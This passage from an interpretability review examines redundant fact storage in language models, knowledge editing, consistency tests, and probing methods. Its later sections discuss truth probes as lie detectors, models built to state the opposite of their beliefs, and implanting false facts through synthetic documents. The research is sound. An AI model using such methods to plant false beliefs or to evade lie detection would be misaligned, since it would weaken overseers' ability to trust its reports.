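Studies from 2026 describe a mixture of shared and separate mechanisms. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports a core of parameters that matter in every language and others that matter mainly in one. English and French overlapped more with each other than either did with Chinese, and removing the language-specific parameters had smaller effects than removing the core. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which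 examines how models match verbs to their subjects, concludes from earlier work that the useful question is when a model shares a mechanism, not whether it does in general.

A model could therefore store a fact once and use separate components to express it in each language. Damage to the shared representation would remove the fact from every language. Ablating only the late layers that produce the Hindi word would remove it from Hindi alone, making one shared representation look like two separate ones. The first experiment in the table therefore has to include the middle layers.

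### Stored but not recalled

The same problem occurs within a single language. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated facts a model never stored from facts it stored but can't recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original article up to the point where the answer appears. It counted as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a question in one direction is where Oasis played their first gig, and a question in the other is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

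The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without writing out any reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. They failed most often on rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from seldom-read articles and 99.5 percent of those from popular ones. It recalled 63.3 percent of the stored facts from seldom-read articles and 84.6 percent of those from popular ones.

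"Stored" has a narrow meaning here. A model that completes an article may have memorized the passage as a string of words, which could be a separate entry from the one it uses to answer questions. The article also gives clues that make the answer easier to guess. Questions that kept the article's wording and questions phrased more naturally gave no significantly different results, which is some evidence against the separate memorized string.

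Letting models reason before they answer gives better evidence that they can have trouble accessing facts they have stored. Models designed for such reasoning used it to recover 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20 percent of the facts they hadn't stored. Calderon and colleagues infer that reasoning helps a model find an existing entry. Reasoning may do this by producing related words that resemble the original passage, which would make even a memorized string easier to reach. To test whether the model relies on such a string, researchers could ablate the parts of the model that complete the passage and see whether it can still answer.

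### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found the clearest case in which the direction of a fact matters. They trained GPT-3 on invented statements such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model named the right person 96.7 percent of the time when given the description, but gave the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when given the name. When it was trained on statements that put the name first, it could not name the person from the description, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. The model could reverse a statement that was in its prompt, so it failed because it had not stored the fact in the reverse direction.

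*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a matching result for a simplified model in which one block of weights links A to B and another links B to A. Training only on statements that go from A to B leaves the second block at zero.

The gap has since narrowed. In 2023, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its stored facts in the original direction and 74 percent in reverse. Reasoning reduced the difference from 9 points to 2. The tests differ, so the numbers don't measure progress exactly, and real facts often appear in both orders in the training text.

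Reverse questions were also no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models associate the two sides of a fact in both directions but fail to recall one direction. But a model can answer a multiple-choice question without the reverse link. If Oasis is among the options, the model can start from each band and check where that band first played. It can do the same when it reasons, by listing likely bands and testing them one at a time. Both results are what we would expect if the fact were stored once and could be recalled in only one direction.

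Training in both directions can remove the failure, but it may do so by making the model store the fact twice. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Other methods hide part of a sentence and make the model fill it in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that these methods work only if training sometimes hides A, the name that comes first, so that the model has to predict it from B. When training never hid A, accuracy on reverse questions fell to zero.

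Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activity behind the two answers. The activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reverse, and a probe had trouble distinguishing the step between them from the step to some other fact. They read this as a sign of two entries, although they tested only linear relations. They also measured the activity where the model produces its answer, which is A in one case and B in the other, so even a shared entry might look different by then.

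Changing the weights would be more informative. Researchers could teach a model an invented fact in both orders, find the weights that the forward answer depends on, and ablate them. If the model could still give the reverse answer and recognize both names, it would be storing the two directions separately.

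## When redundancy makes a model contradict itself

If a model stores a fact separately for two languages or two directions, one copy can be right and the other wrong, and the model's answer then depends on how someone asks. Such contradictions can also have other causes, so they don't prove that storage is redundant. Knowing which kind of consistency has failed helps identify the cause.

### Three kinds of consistency

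| Kind | What it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase consistency | Questions with the same meaning get the same answer. | Reword a question several times and compare the answers. |
| Logical consistency | All the answers could be true together. | Ask a question, then ask its negation or something that follows from the answer. |
| Internal-output agreement | The output matches the information in the model's activity. | Read the answer from the activations with a probe and compare it with the output. |

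A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other two. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. It did the same when the prompt listed the options in reverse order, so it passed a simple paraphrase test. It failed the logical test, because only 38 percent of its answers were correct when the researchers negated the question. It also failed the third test, because a probe of its activity ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96 percent of the time, even though its answers did not distinguish between them.

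Larger models often fail paraphrase tests, but their average accuracy doesn't show it. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models factual and mathematical questions in several wordings. They turned off random sampling, so differences between answers came from the wording. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, yet up to 23 percent of questions switched between right and wrong. If ten answers out of a hundred become wrong and ten others become right, the average stays the same.

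Rewordings of the same question received conflicting grades in up to 47 percent of cases. For factual questions, this figure only approximates how often the model contradicted itself. A model that guesses wrongly once and declines to answer once gets two different grades without contradicting itself, because "not attempted" was a separate grade. Two different wrong answers get the same grade even though they contradict each other. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) also treats two different wrong dates as agreement, because it aims to separate facts a model lacks from facts the model retrieves only sometimes.

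Negation is still difficult for recent models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added words such as "not" and "never" to questions that models had answered correctly. A model might still answer Madrid when asked what is not the capital of Spain. The eight models repeated their original answers in 37 to 71 percent of cases (52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5). These figures may overstate how often models misunderstand negation in ordinary text, because the questions are unnatural and a model that treats "not" as a typing error would also repeat its answer.

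Passing these tests doesn't make a model accurate. According to *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), accuracy and paraphrase consistency rise together in larger models, with a correlation of 0.79, but in smaller models the correlation is −0.51. A weak model can be very consistent if it always gives the same wrong answer. Agreement between a model's internal activity and its output doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Cheang, Chan and colleagues found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* (2026) that some false answers come with internal activity much like that of true ones.

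### From several entries to conflicting answers

The argument that redundancy causes contradictions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model can have several entries for the same fact.
2. Training or editing can change one entry and leave the others as they were.
3. Different questions use different entries.
4. The model can therefore give conflicting answers after such a change.

Suppose a model has two entries for a French violinist's nationality. It uses one when someone asks where she is from, and the other when someone asks who the president of her country is. If an edit changes only the first entry, the model will give her new nationality but still name the French president.

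Some evidence suggests that models store the same fact more than once. Hochman and colleagues found that different sets of layers could each retrieve the same fact, and *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes earlier work on "degenerate knowledge neurons", separate groups of neurons that can each express the same fact. To see whether a model uses different copies for different questions, *Knowledge Localization* (2024) compared the neurons that matter for a fact across similar queries. It distinguishes facts whose neurons are consistent from facts whose neurons aren't. But neurons that differ between two wordings may be processing the wording rather than storing the fact.

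Knowledge editing allows a more direct test, because researchers know which fact they changed and can ask about it in many ways.

### What an edit changes

A common editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which alters one table of weights in one MLP. The table W turns an input vector k into the output Wk. Let k be the input when the model reads the violinist's name, and v the output that would make the model answer "Japan". In a simplified form, ROME replaces W with

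W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new table gives exactly v for the input k. For any other input j, the output changes by the same correction, v − Wk, multiplied by kᵀj / kᵀk. If k is (1, 0), a rewording that produces the input (0.8, 0.6) gets 80 percent of the correction, and one that produces (0, 1) gets none. So the edit can miss a paraphrase whose input is too different, and can alter facts about another violinist whose input is too similar. The full method uses statistics about typical inputs to limit these unintended changes. *ALOE* (2026) uses "address problem" for choosing which inputs to affect and "write problem" for choosing what to add.

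This formula does not require the old fact to be in W. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared where a fact seemed to be with where editing worked, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. To locate a fact, the researchers added noise to the subject's name, restored the original activity in a few layers, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They then edited the fact with ROME at various layers.

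ROME worked almost perfectly at every layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the location results raised this only to 94.8 percent. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

If editing only overrides the old entry, that entry should survive. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues tested this in *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), using three models edited with ROME or with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that edits many facts at once. For each combination of model and method, they used one group of edits to find a small set of weights in the edited table whose removal would restore the original answers, then tested the removal on another group. The original answer became more likely than the edited one in 68 to 82 percent of the new cases. Removing the same weights for every edit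 can't supply the missing facts, so the facts must have survived in the remaining weights. Both groups covered the same ten types of fact, so the removal may work less well on other types.

This is good evidence that editing can leave an old entry intact. The effect on related answers is less consistent. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested models on facts that follow from an edit. For example, if Lionel Messi joins a new team, the league he plays in may change too. They counted only successful edits and only questions the model could answer beforehand. Average accuracy was between 38 and 66 percent. Stating the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" worked better than ROME, by 29 points in a LLaMA model, so the model could make many of these inferences when given the fact that way.

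Even these scores may be too high. *PropMEND* (2025) found that for 31.9 percent of the questions it used from the same benchmark, the answer appeared word for word in the edit, so a model could answer them correctly by repeating that text.

Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures for each of three models edited with ROME. The models gave their old answers in only 20.5 to 27 percent of these failures. In the rest, they gave another wrong answer or a phrase such as "unknown". Untouched entries should usually produce the old answer, so most of these failures look more like damage to recall than like a conflict between two working entries.

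Newer editing methods can still leave such conflicts. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, used three on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one case the edited model gave the new answer, "DC Universe", to an open question, but chose the old one, "New Gods", when both were options. Listing the old answer may have helped the model retrieve it, but some trace of the old association must have survived. Repeated edits also left residues that made the changes harder to reverse.

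### Two questions that use different layers

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) provides the best evidence that an edited model uses different parts to answer different questions. Shi trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship. When asked directly, the models gave the new fact 97 to 100 percent of the time. But when a question required a second step, such as naming the head of state of that person's country, they were right only about 30 percent of the time, compared with 51 to 54 percent for the original facts.

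The second step takes the country from the middle layers, but the training mainly changed what happens near the output. Shi tested this explanation by replacing the activity for the person's country with the original model's activity when it reads the new country's name. In Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions to about 54 percent, from between 21 and 28 percent depending on the editing method. Inserting the activity for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent.

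Shi then added a training-loss penalty that pulls the activity for a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" the person towards the activity for the new country's name. Models trained this way answered 62 to 71 percent of the two-step questions correctly without training on any.

These experiments support the premise that different questions can use different entries, at least in edited models. They don't show that the models had two entries before the edit. A model may have had one entry for the person's citizenship, and the edit may have added another that only direct questions use, creating both the redundancy and the contradiction. In 25 to 56 percent of the wrong answers after ordinary fine-tuning or a related method, the models made a different kind of error, naming the new country instead of its head of state.

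If an edit fails because it reaches too few layers, writing the fact into more of them might help. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used ROME to write each fact into six layers of GPT-J instead of one. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 16.1 to 31.6 percent, but only because of questions in which the edited fact was the second step, where the new answer is also the final answer. When the edited fact was the first step, accuracy fell from 28.3 to 23.3 percent.

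Part of the gain may therefore have come from the model giving the new answer too readily. The side effects are also consistent with this. The score for leaving facts about similar subjects unchanged fell from 76.3 to 17.0, and the model's text became much more repetitive.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also change facts it should leave alone. In Shi's tests on Qwen2.5, the model had known the same type of fact about other subjects, but only 42 percent of those facts were still correct after the edit. The added penalty, combined with a second one that discourages changes to these facts, raised this to 66 percent.

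### Entries that outvote an error

Redundancy can also prevent contradictions. Suppose a model has three entries for a fact, each independently right with probability 0.8, and it uses the answer that most of them support. The probability that at least two are right is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The vote is more reliable than any single entry, and it gives the same answer whenever the model uses all three entries. The arithmetic heuristics combine similarly, by adding their support for each number. Redundancy leads to contradictions only when the model uses the entries separately to answer questions.

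Voting lowers accuracy if the entries are usually wrong. If each entry has a 0.3 probability of being right, the majority is right only 21.6 percent of the time. Faghih and colleagues' results show both effects when the votes are a model's answers to different wordings of a question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 averaged 89.7 percent and its majority answer scored 93.6 percent. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4o averaged 17.4 percent and its majority answer scored 16.3 percent.

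These votes combine outputs rather than entries inside the model, but the same arithmetic applies. That arithmetic assumes that errors are independent. If a model learned all three entries from the same mistaken web page, all three would give the same wrong answer.

### Contradictions without a second entry

A model may also contradict itself when it has only one entry. In Qwen3-0.6B, information about whether a conclusion was valid reached the output. The logit for YES minus the logit for NO was higher for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 89 percent of the time. But the difference was always positive, so the model always answered YES. For example, if valid conclusions scored 5 and invalid ones scored 3, a model that answers YES to anything above 0 would answer YES to both.

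Villuri and colleagues subtracted a fixed number, chosen using other problems, from this difference, and accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. They then tested 90 combinations of wording and answer labels across five models. Accuracy depended closely on how far the scores were from the threshold, while the ranking of the conclusions changed much less. The same internal judgement can therefore lead to different answers under different wordings. The experiment concerned judgements the model computes from a prompt, but a stored fact could go wrong at the same late stage. The threshold was already about right in the 4-billion-parameter version, so this explanation fits small models best.

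Models can also fail at negation without a second entry for the fact. Yoon and colleagues found that "not" weakens the attention heads that retrieve the original answer and activates neurons that favour another answer of the same type, such as Paris instead of Madrid. If the original answer has strong support, this suppression may be too weak. The models repeated their original answer after negation more often when they had been more confident in it. The support for "Madrid" could come from several parallel paths or from a single strong one.

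### A false rule applied consistently

Storing knowledge once removes conflicts between copies, but the one copy may be false. To study when training favours the truth, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers on text in which half of the solutions to mathematics problems were wrong. In one condition the errors were random, and in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

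The usual measure, pair accuracy, is the percentage of cases in which a model finds the correct solution more likely than one particular wrong solution. This can be misleading. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each of five wrong answers 0.1. The correct answer wins every comparison, so pair accuracy is 100 percent, although the model gives half of its probability to errors. Krestnikov's main measure counts all the wrong answers that the error generator could produce:

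share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong))

In the example, the share is 50 percent, the same as for a model that only reproduces how often right and wrong solutions occur in the text.

Models with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer a share of 59.4 percent when the errors were random and 50.1 percent when the errors followed one rule. On a second set of problems, the shares were 59.0 and 48.8 percent. Pair accuracy for random errors on that second set was 87.4 percent, which makes the preference for truth look much stronger than it is. Smaller models showed the preference on only one of the two sets.

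Krestnikov originally argued that description length explains when a model favours the truth, but has since withdrawn the claim that the experiments demonstrate this. Under this explanation, a learner that compresses its data should favour the correct rule over random errors, because the rule is short and the errors require a long list. A false rule can be as short as the correct one, in which case the learner has no reason to prefer either. Making the false rule longer should therefore have raised the share of the correct answer, but when the false rule required 64 stored constants instead of one, that share fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent.

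Whether the model could predict the error mattered more. In models with 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.9 percent when errors were random and 43.4 percent when one visible digit in the problem determined the error. Even in the second case, the correct answer was more likely than that particular error. With the simplest false rule, the model slightly favoured the truth over a single consistent error, at 55.6 percent, which is also an exception to the general pattern. These results are evidence that small models often fail to reject a false rule they can learn, but not that they prefer the shorter rule.

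Larger models can learn coherent falsehoods too. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examined how to implant false facts by training models on artificial documents. Making the documents consistent with one another and direct in stating the false fact mattered more than making them look realistic.

A model with one false rule may pass every paraphrase test, but a logical test can sometimes expose the error. Suppose the rule adds 1 to every product. The model then gives 15 for 2 × 7 but 7 + 9 = 16 for 2 × 3 + 2 × 4, although the two expressions are equal. If a model instead learns from text in which France and Japan have swapped names everywhere, along with Paris and Tokyo and everything else that would reveal the swap, its answers can all be consistent with each other, and only a comparison with the real world will show that they are false. When Krestnikov trained models on an equal mix of real Wikipedia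 paragraphs and paragraphs with consistent substitutions of this kind, the models assigned higher probability to the true version in only 46 to 49 percent of pairs.

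## What a probe finds when information is stored several times

A model that gives a false answer may still contain the true one. To find out, researchers usually train a probe on its activity, as Villuri and colleagues did with the model that answered YES to every question. People then tend to treat the probe's success as evidence for three different claims:

- The information is present in the activity.
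- The model uses it to produce its answer.
- The place where the probe found it is where the model stores it.

High probe accuracy directly supports only the claim that the information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that activity can contain information from earlier steps that no later step uses. Redundancy makes the other two claims even harder to establish, because a probe may find one copy while the model uses another.

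### Two copies of one number

Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers, left and right. Both equal y, which is 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false. The model's answer depends only on the sign of the right number. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses the same pair of numbers to explain why a common test of probes can mislead.

A linear probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results. The weights form a direction, w, which researchers can erase from the activity h by replacing h with

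h − (h·w / w·w) w

All four probes in the table read y perfectly, but erasing their directions has different effects.

| Probe's direction | Activity after erasure | Model's answer | Can a new probe still read y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), left number only | (0, y) | Unchanged | Yes |
| (0, 1), right number only | (y, 0) | Lost | Yes |
| (1, 1), both equally | (0, 0) | Lost | No |
| (2, 1), mostly the left number | (−0.2y, 0.4y) | Unchanged, but with a weaker signal | Yes |

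A researcher who happened to train the (1, 0) probe would conclude that the model doesn't use y, while one who trained the (0, 1) probe would conclude that it does. Only erasing (1, 1) removes y from the layer. The (1, 0) probe is also misleading about storage, because it reads y from a number that could be removed without affecting the model.

### Is the probe doing the work?

The best-known early safeguards for probes test whether the information is present at all. A flexible probe can learn a task from its own training examples, so it may succeed even if the model has learned little about it. Probes can even do well on untrained networks.

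Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested whether probes of ELMo, a language model from 2018, could succeed by memorizing. The probes predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one in every context, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing the tags. A small neural network scored 97.3 percent on the real task and 92.8 percent on the control task, while a linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent. The linear probe's result is better evidence about ELMo because that probe was almost as accurate on the real task but worse at memorizing.

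Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a control task gives a word like *love* the same tag everywhere, although it can be a noun or a verb. The task therefore rewards pure memorization and doesn't resemble real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that had looked the most selective in another comparison scored 74.5 percent on a control task, which would have made it the least selective.

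*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the tags to someone who already has the model's activity. One of its two methods uses a prequential code, which is shorter if the probe learns from fewer examples. The other also counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. By the second method, the real tags took 85,000 bits at one layer of ELMo and the random tags took 470,000, although the probe was 97.5 percent accurate on the real tags and 91.9 percent accurate on the random ones. At the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 percent, compared with 93.7 percent on the real ones), but the real tags still took fewer bits.

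This measure is more informative than accuracy, but it wouldn't distinguish the left number from the right one in the example above. Both contain y in an equally simple form, so probes on either would have the same description length and do equally well on a control task.

### Erasing more than one direction

To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the model's activity. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing, which erases a probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. They then measured how the model behaved with all those directions erased. Many researchers use a shorter version that erases only one direction.

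Jiang tested the shorter version on small models with four layers and 128 numbers per layer. One task, parity, required the model to track whether it had seen an odd or even number of 1s. After Jiang erased a probe's direction, a new probe was as accurate as the first. In one model, probe accuracy went from 98.7 to 98.8 percent. On parity and a task about rearranging three objects, erasing one direction lowered the models' own accuracy by at most 4.9 percent, so the information looked almost unused.

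Erasing up to 100 directions, by contrast, removed between 78 and 98 percent of the models' accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model design. Erasing the same number of random directions removed 4 percent or less. The models did depend on the information, but a single direction held only a small part of it.

In models with 130 and 160 million parameters, probes still found the information in 12 of 16 cases after Jiang had erased 256 directions. Jiang attributes this to redundancy in their wider layers.

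Erasing so much can cause unrelated damage. On a task about nested brackets, removing 100 random directions cut the small models' accuracy above chance by between 31 and 64 percent, so a large drop there doesn't prove much by itself. The method also misses information that linear probes can't read. In one run on parity, no linear probe could find the answer after 23 erasures, yet the model still solved the task, possibly because the information survived in a form those probes can't read.

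Jiang's results affect how to read other findings that a model doesn't use certain information. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) used probes to find depth, distance and the bracket at the top of the stack in a model's activity. Erasing the probes' directions for depth and distance had almost no effect, while blocking the attention that carries the top bracket destroyed performance. This is good evidence that the model uses the top bracket, but weaker evidence that it ignores depth and distance, unless new probes also fail to find them after the erasure.

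### Readable in one place, used in another

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and conclude that the model holds the information where the probe is most accurate. In Pythia-160M, Jiang found that a probe for bracket depth was most accurate at layer 11, but erasing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a larger mismatch in image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activity corresponding to the objects, but patching that activity didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, patching it changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count.

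Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited probes to a few neurons, sometimes just one, and found neurons that seemed dedicated to properties such as whether a text is Python code. But if two neurons are copies, the second adds no information, so a probe limited to the fewest neurons necessary will include only one of them.

The result also depends on the probe's training examples. Gurnee and colleagues note that a probe trained to separate politicians' names from random words may find a neuron for people in general, because few of the random words refer to people.

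### Choosing among accurate probes

When many directions are equally readable, how the probe is trained determines which one it finds. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes to predict people's birth years from the activity of Llama-2-7B. They compared ordinary regression with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights in the probe, much as weight decay does in a network.

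To test a probe, the researchers ran the model on the name of someone born in, say, the 1920s, and replaced the activity along the probe's direction with the value for someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction, its prediction should move towards the 1980s.

The ordinary probe fitted the birth years best, but swapping activity along its direction left the average squared error, measured in decades, at 13.7, the same as without a swap. Swapping along the best ridge probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved with a direction trained specifically to make the swap work. Neither of these two directions gave full control over the answer.

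The weight that a probe gives to each independent direction in the activity explains the difference:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty, which is zero for ordinary regression. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the birth year, while another hardly varies, with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.25 and 10, so the probe puts most of its weight on the direction that hardly varies. If λ/n is 1, the weights become 0.2 and 0.001.

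The penalty would help in the two-number example too. Weights of 1 and 0 have squares that add up to 1, while two weights of 0.5 have squares that add up to 0.5. Ridge regression therefore weights both copies equally, which gives the one direction whose erasure removes y completely. Copies in a real model may differ in size and noise, so the penalty doesn't guarantee this result.

Testing a probe on new examples doesn't always reveal the problem. It did in Llama-2-7B, where the ordinary probe did worse than the ridge probe on new names. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial task, the ordinary probe was more accurate even on new data, yet intervening with it had no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ by how much an intervention changes the output. Their evidence comes from one language model and numerical properties, whereas most probes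 are trained to detect yes-or-no properties.

### From truth probes to beliefs

Researchers have hoped to use one such yes-or-no probe, the truth probe, to detect lies. In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed a way to train one without telling it which statements are true. They turned each question into two statements, one for each answer, and trained a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimize

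(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, since exactly one statement should be true. The second term prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to both. But a probe can also keep both terms small by tracking any other property that belongs to exactly one statement in each pair, such as "most people would accept this".

In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (2023), the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann gave conceptual reasons to doubt that such probes find beliefs. They also reported failures in LLaMA 30B for both this method and probes trained on labelled statements. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they proposed four requirements for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model.

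In the peer-reviewed paper *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied these four requirements and reached a more favourable conclusion. Large models distinguished true statements from false ones well, and probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. To test use, they steered models by adding to their activity along a probe's direction, which reliably changed the models' behaviour.

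### A scholar in the year 1500

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested whether models use truth directions by removing them. When asked to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models called 41 to 89 percent of falsehoods from that period true, compared with 3 to 6 percent without the persona. Truth probe readings also moved towards "true", as if the persona had changed an internal judgement that then changed the answers.

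Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0 to 13 percent. For example, if the persona had raised the share of falsehoods called true from 5 to 65 percent, a 13 percent reduction would lower that share only to about 57 percent. A probe trained where the model produces its answer correlated closely with that answer (0.82 to 0.94) but accounted for only 1 to 18 percent of the persona's effect.

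Ghosh concludes that some other feature carries the persona's effect. As in the two-number example, the model might instead use another copy of the truth signal that the removal left in place. The results rule this out only if new probes also fail to find the signal after the removal. The copy might be specific to the persona, since *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas.

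The study is a short forum post about linear probes, and Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less certain of the mechanism.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found a much smaller shift in truth-probe scores in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They gave 15 historical personas, including Darwin, to Llama 3.3 70B and scored statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Fine-tuning the model to speak as a persona raised the score of falsehoods from that persona's time by only 0.05. Prompting also changed what the model said far more than it changed the probe scores, although falsehoods the persona would have believed scored slightly higher than ones it would have rejected.

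The two studies therefore differ on how far the probes follow a persona, perhaps partly because they used different models and statements. Both conclude that a model can assert a falsehood in character without relying on the truth direction.

The probe readings in Sturgeon and colleagues' study still correlated with behaviour. When someone challenged a falsehood that a fine-tuned model had just asserted, the model defended it 14 percent of the time. It defended about 27 percent of statements with high probe scores and 7 percent of those with low ones. This link is weak, and it could exist even if the model does not use the direction. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model treats it as true.

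### Steering and removal can disagree

Redundancy could produce both Mendozza and Søgaard's steering result and Ghosh's, which seem to contradict each other. Suppose a model adds the left and right numbers and answers "true" if the total is positive. For a true statement, the activity is (1, 1) and the total is 2. Removing the left number leaves 1, so the answer doesn't change. Adding −3 to the left number instead makes the total −1, and the answer becomes "false". Steering along a direction can therefore change an answer even when removing that direction doesn't.

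Some truth directions pass both tests. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering Qwen2-7B-Instruct along a direction for correct answers changed its error rate on questions that invite common misconceptions, while steering along random directions changed the rate by less than a point. The paper also reports that erasing the direction impairs the model. But these were ordinary questions, and a model could use a truth direction for those and another feature when it plays a scholar from 1500. This result and Ghosh's would then both be right.

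A model may also have several truth directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that some directions in Llama-8B work across subjects and others work for only one. The subject-specific directions had a much stronger effect on the model's answers, so removing only a general direction could leave the more influential ones in place.

Other studies have found truth probes with no such influence. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 25 prompts on which Minerva-7B gave a false answer although the true one was present in its activity. A probe separated true from false premises with 77 percent accuracy, but removing its direction never restored the true answer. Removing the direction for the false word did so in 11 cases.

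In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered the truth perfectly from a model that never answered truthfully in one kind of context. Steering along the probe's direction produced no true answers in 1,000 attempts at any strength in the main test. But these strengths were at most 8.6 percent of the typical size of the residual stream, so the steering may have been too weak to overcome what the model had learned in training.

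To judge whether truth probes can detect lies, researchers also need models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built 13 such models and used the models' written reasoning to check what they believed. Probes that had worked on models told to lie did much worse on these. A detector that read the written reasoning was still accurate 82 percent of the time, averaged over lies and honest answers. This was partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

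## Whether different analyses of one model agree

Probes trained in different ways on the same model activations can lead researchers to opposite conclusions about what information the model uses. Explanations based on circuits, learned dictionaries or algorithms can conflict too. Interpretations of a model are consistent if another method, dataset, random seed or unit of analysis yields a compatible explanation.

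Two different explanations of a network can both be right if they describe it at different levels. For example, one may say that the network adds modulo 97, and another that it multiplies sines and cosines. Whether clock and pizza networks use one method or two also depends on the level of description. Futrell and Mahowald make a similar point about linguistics. They consider language models a success for theories based on patterns of usage, but also compatible with theories based on generative rules.

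According to *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, a high-level description is legitimate if people can intervene at that level and reliably predict the result. Biologists can treat a drug dose as a cause if it has the predicted effect across cell lines and laboratories, even though the molecular details vary. Explanations conflict when they predict different results for the same intervention. If one implies that removing an attention head will change the answer and another that it won't, at least one is wrong.

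### Two circuits for one function

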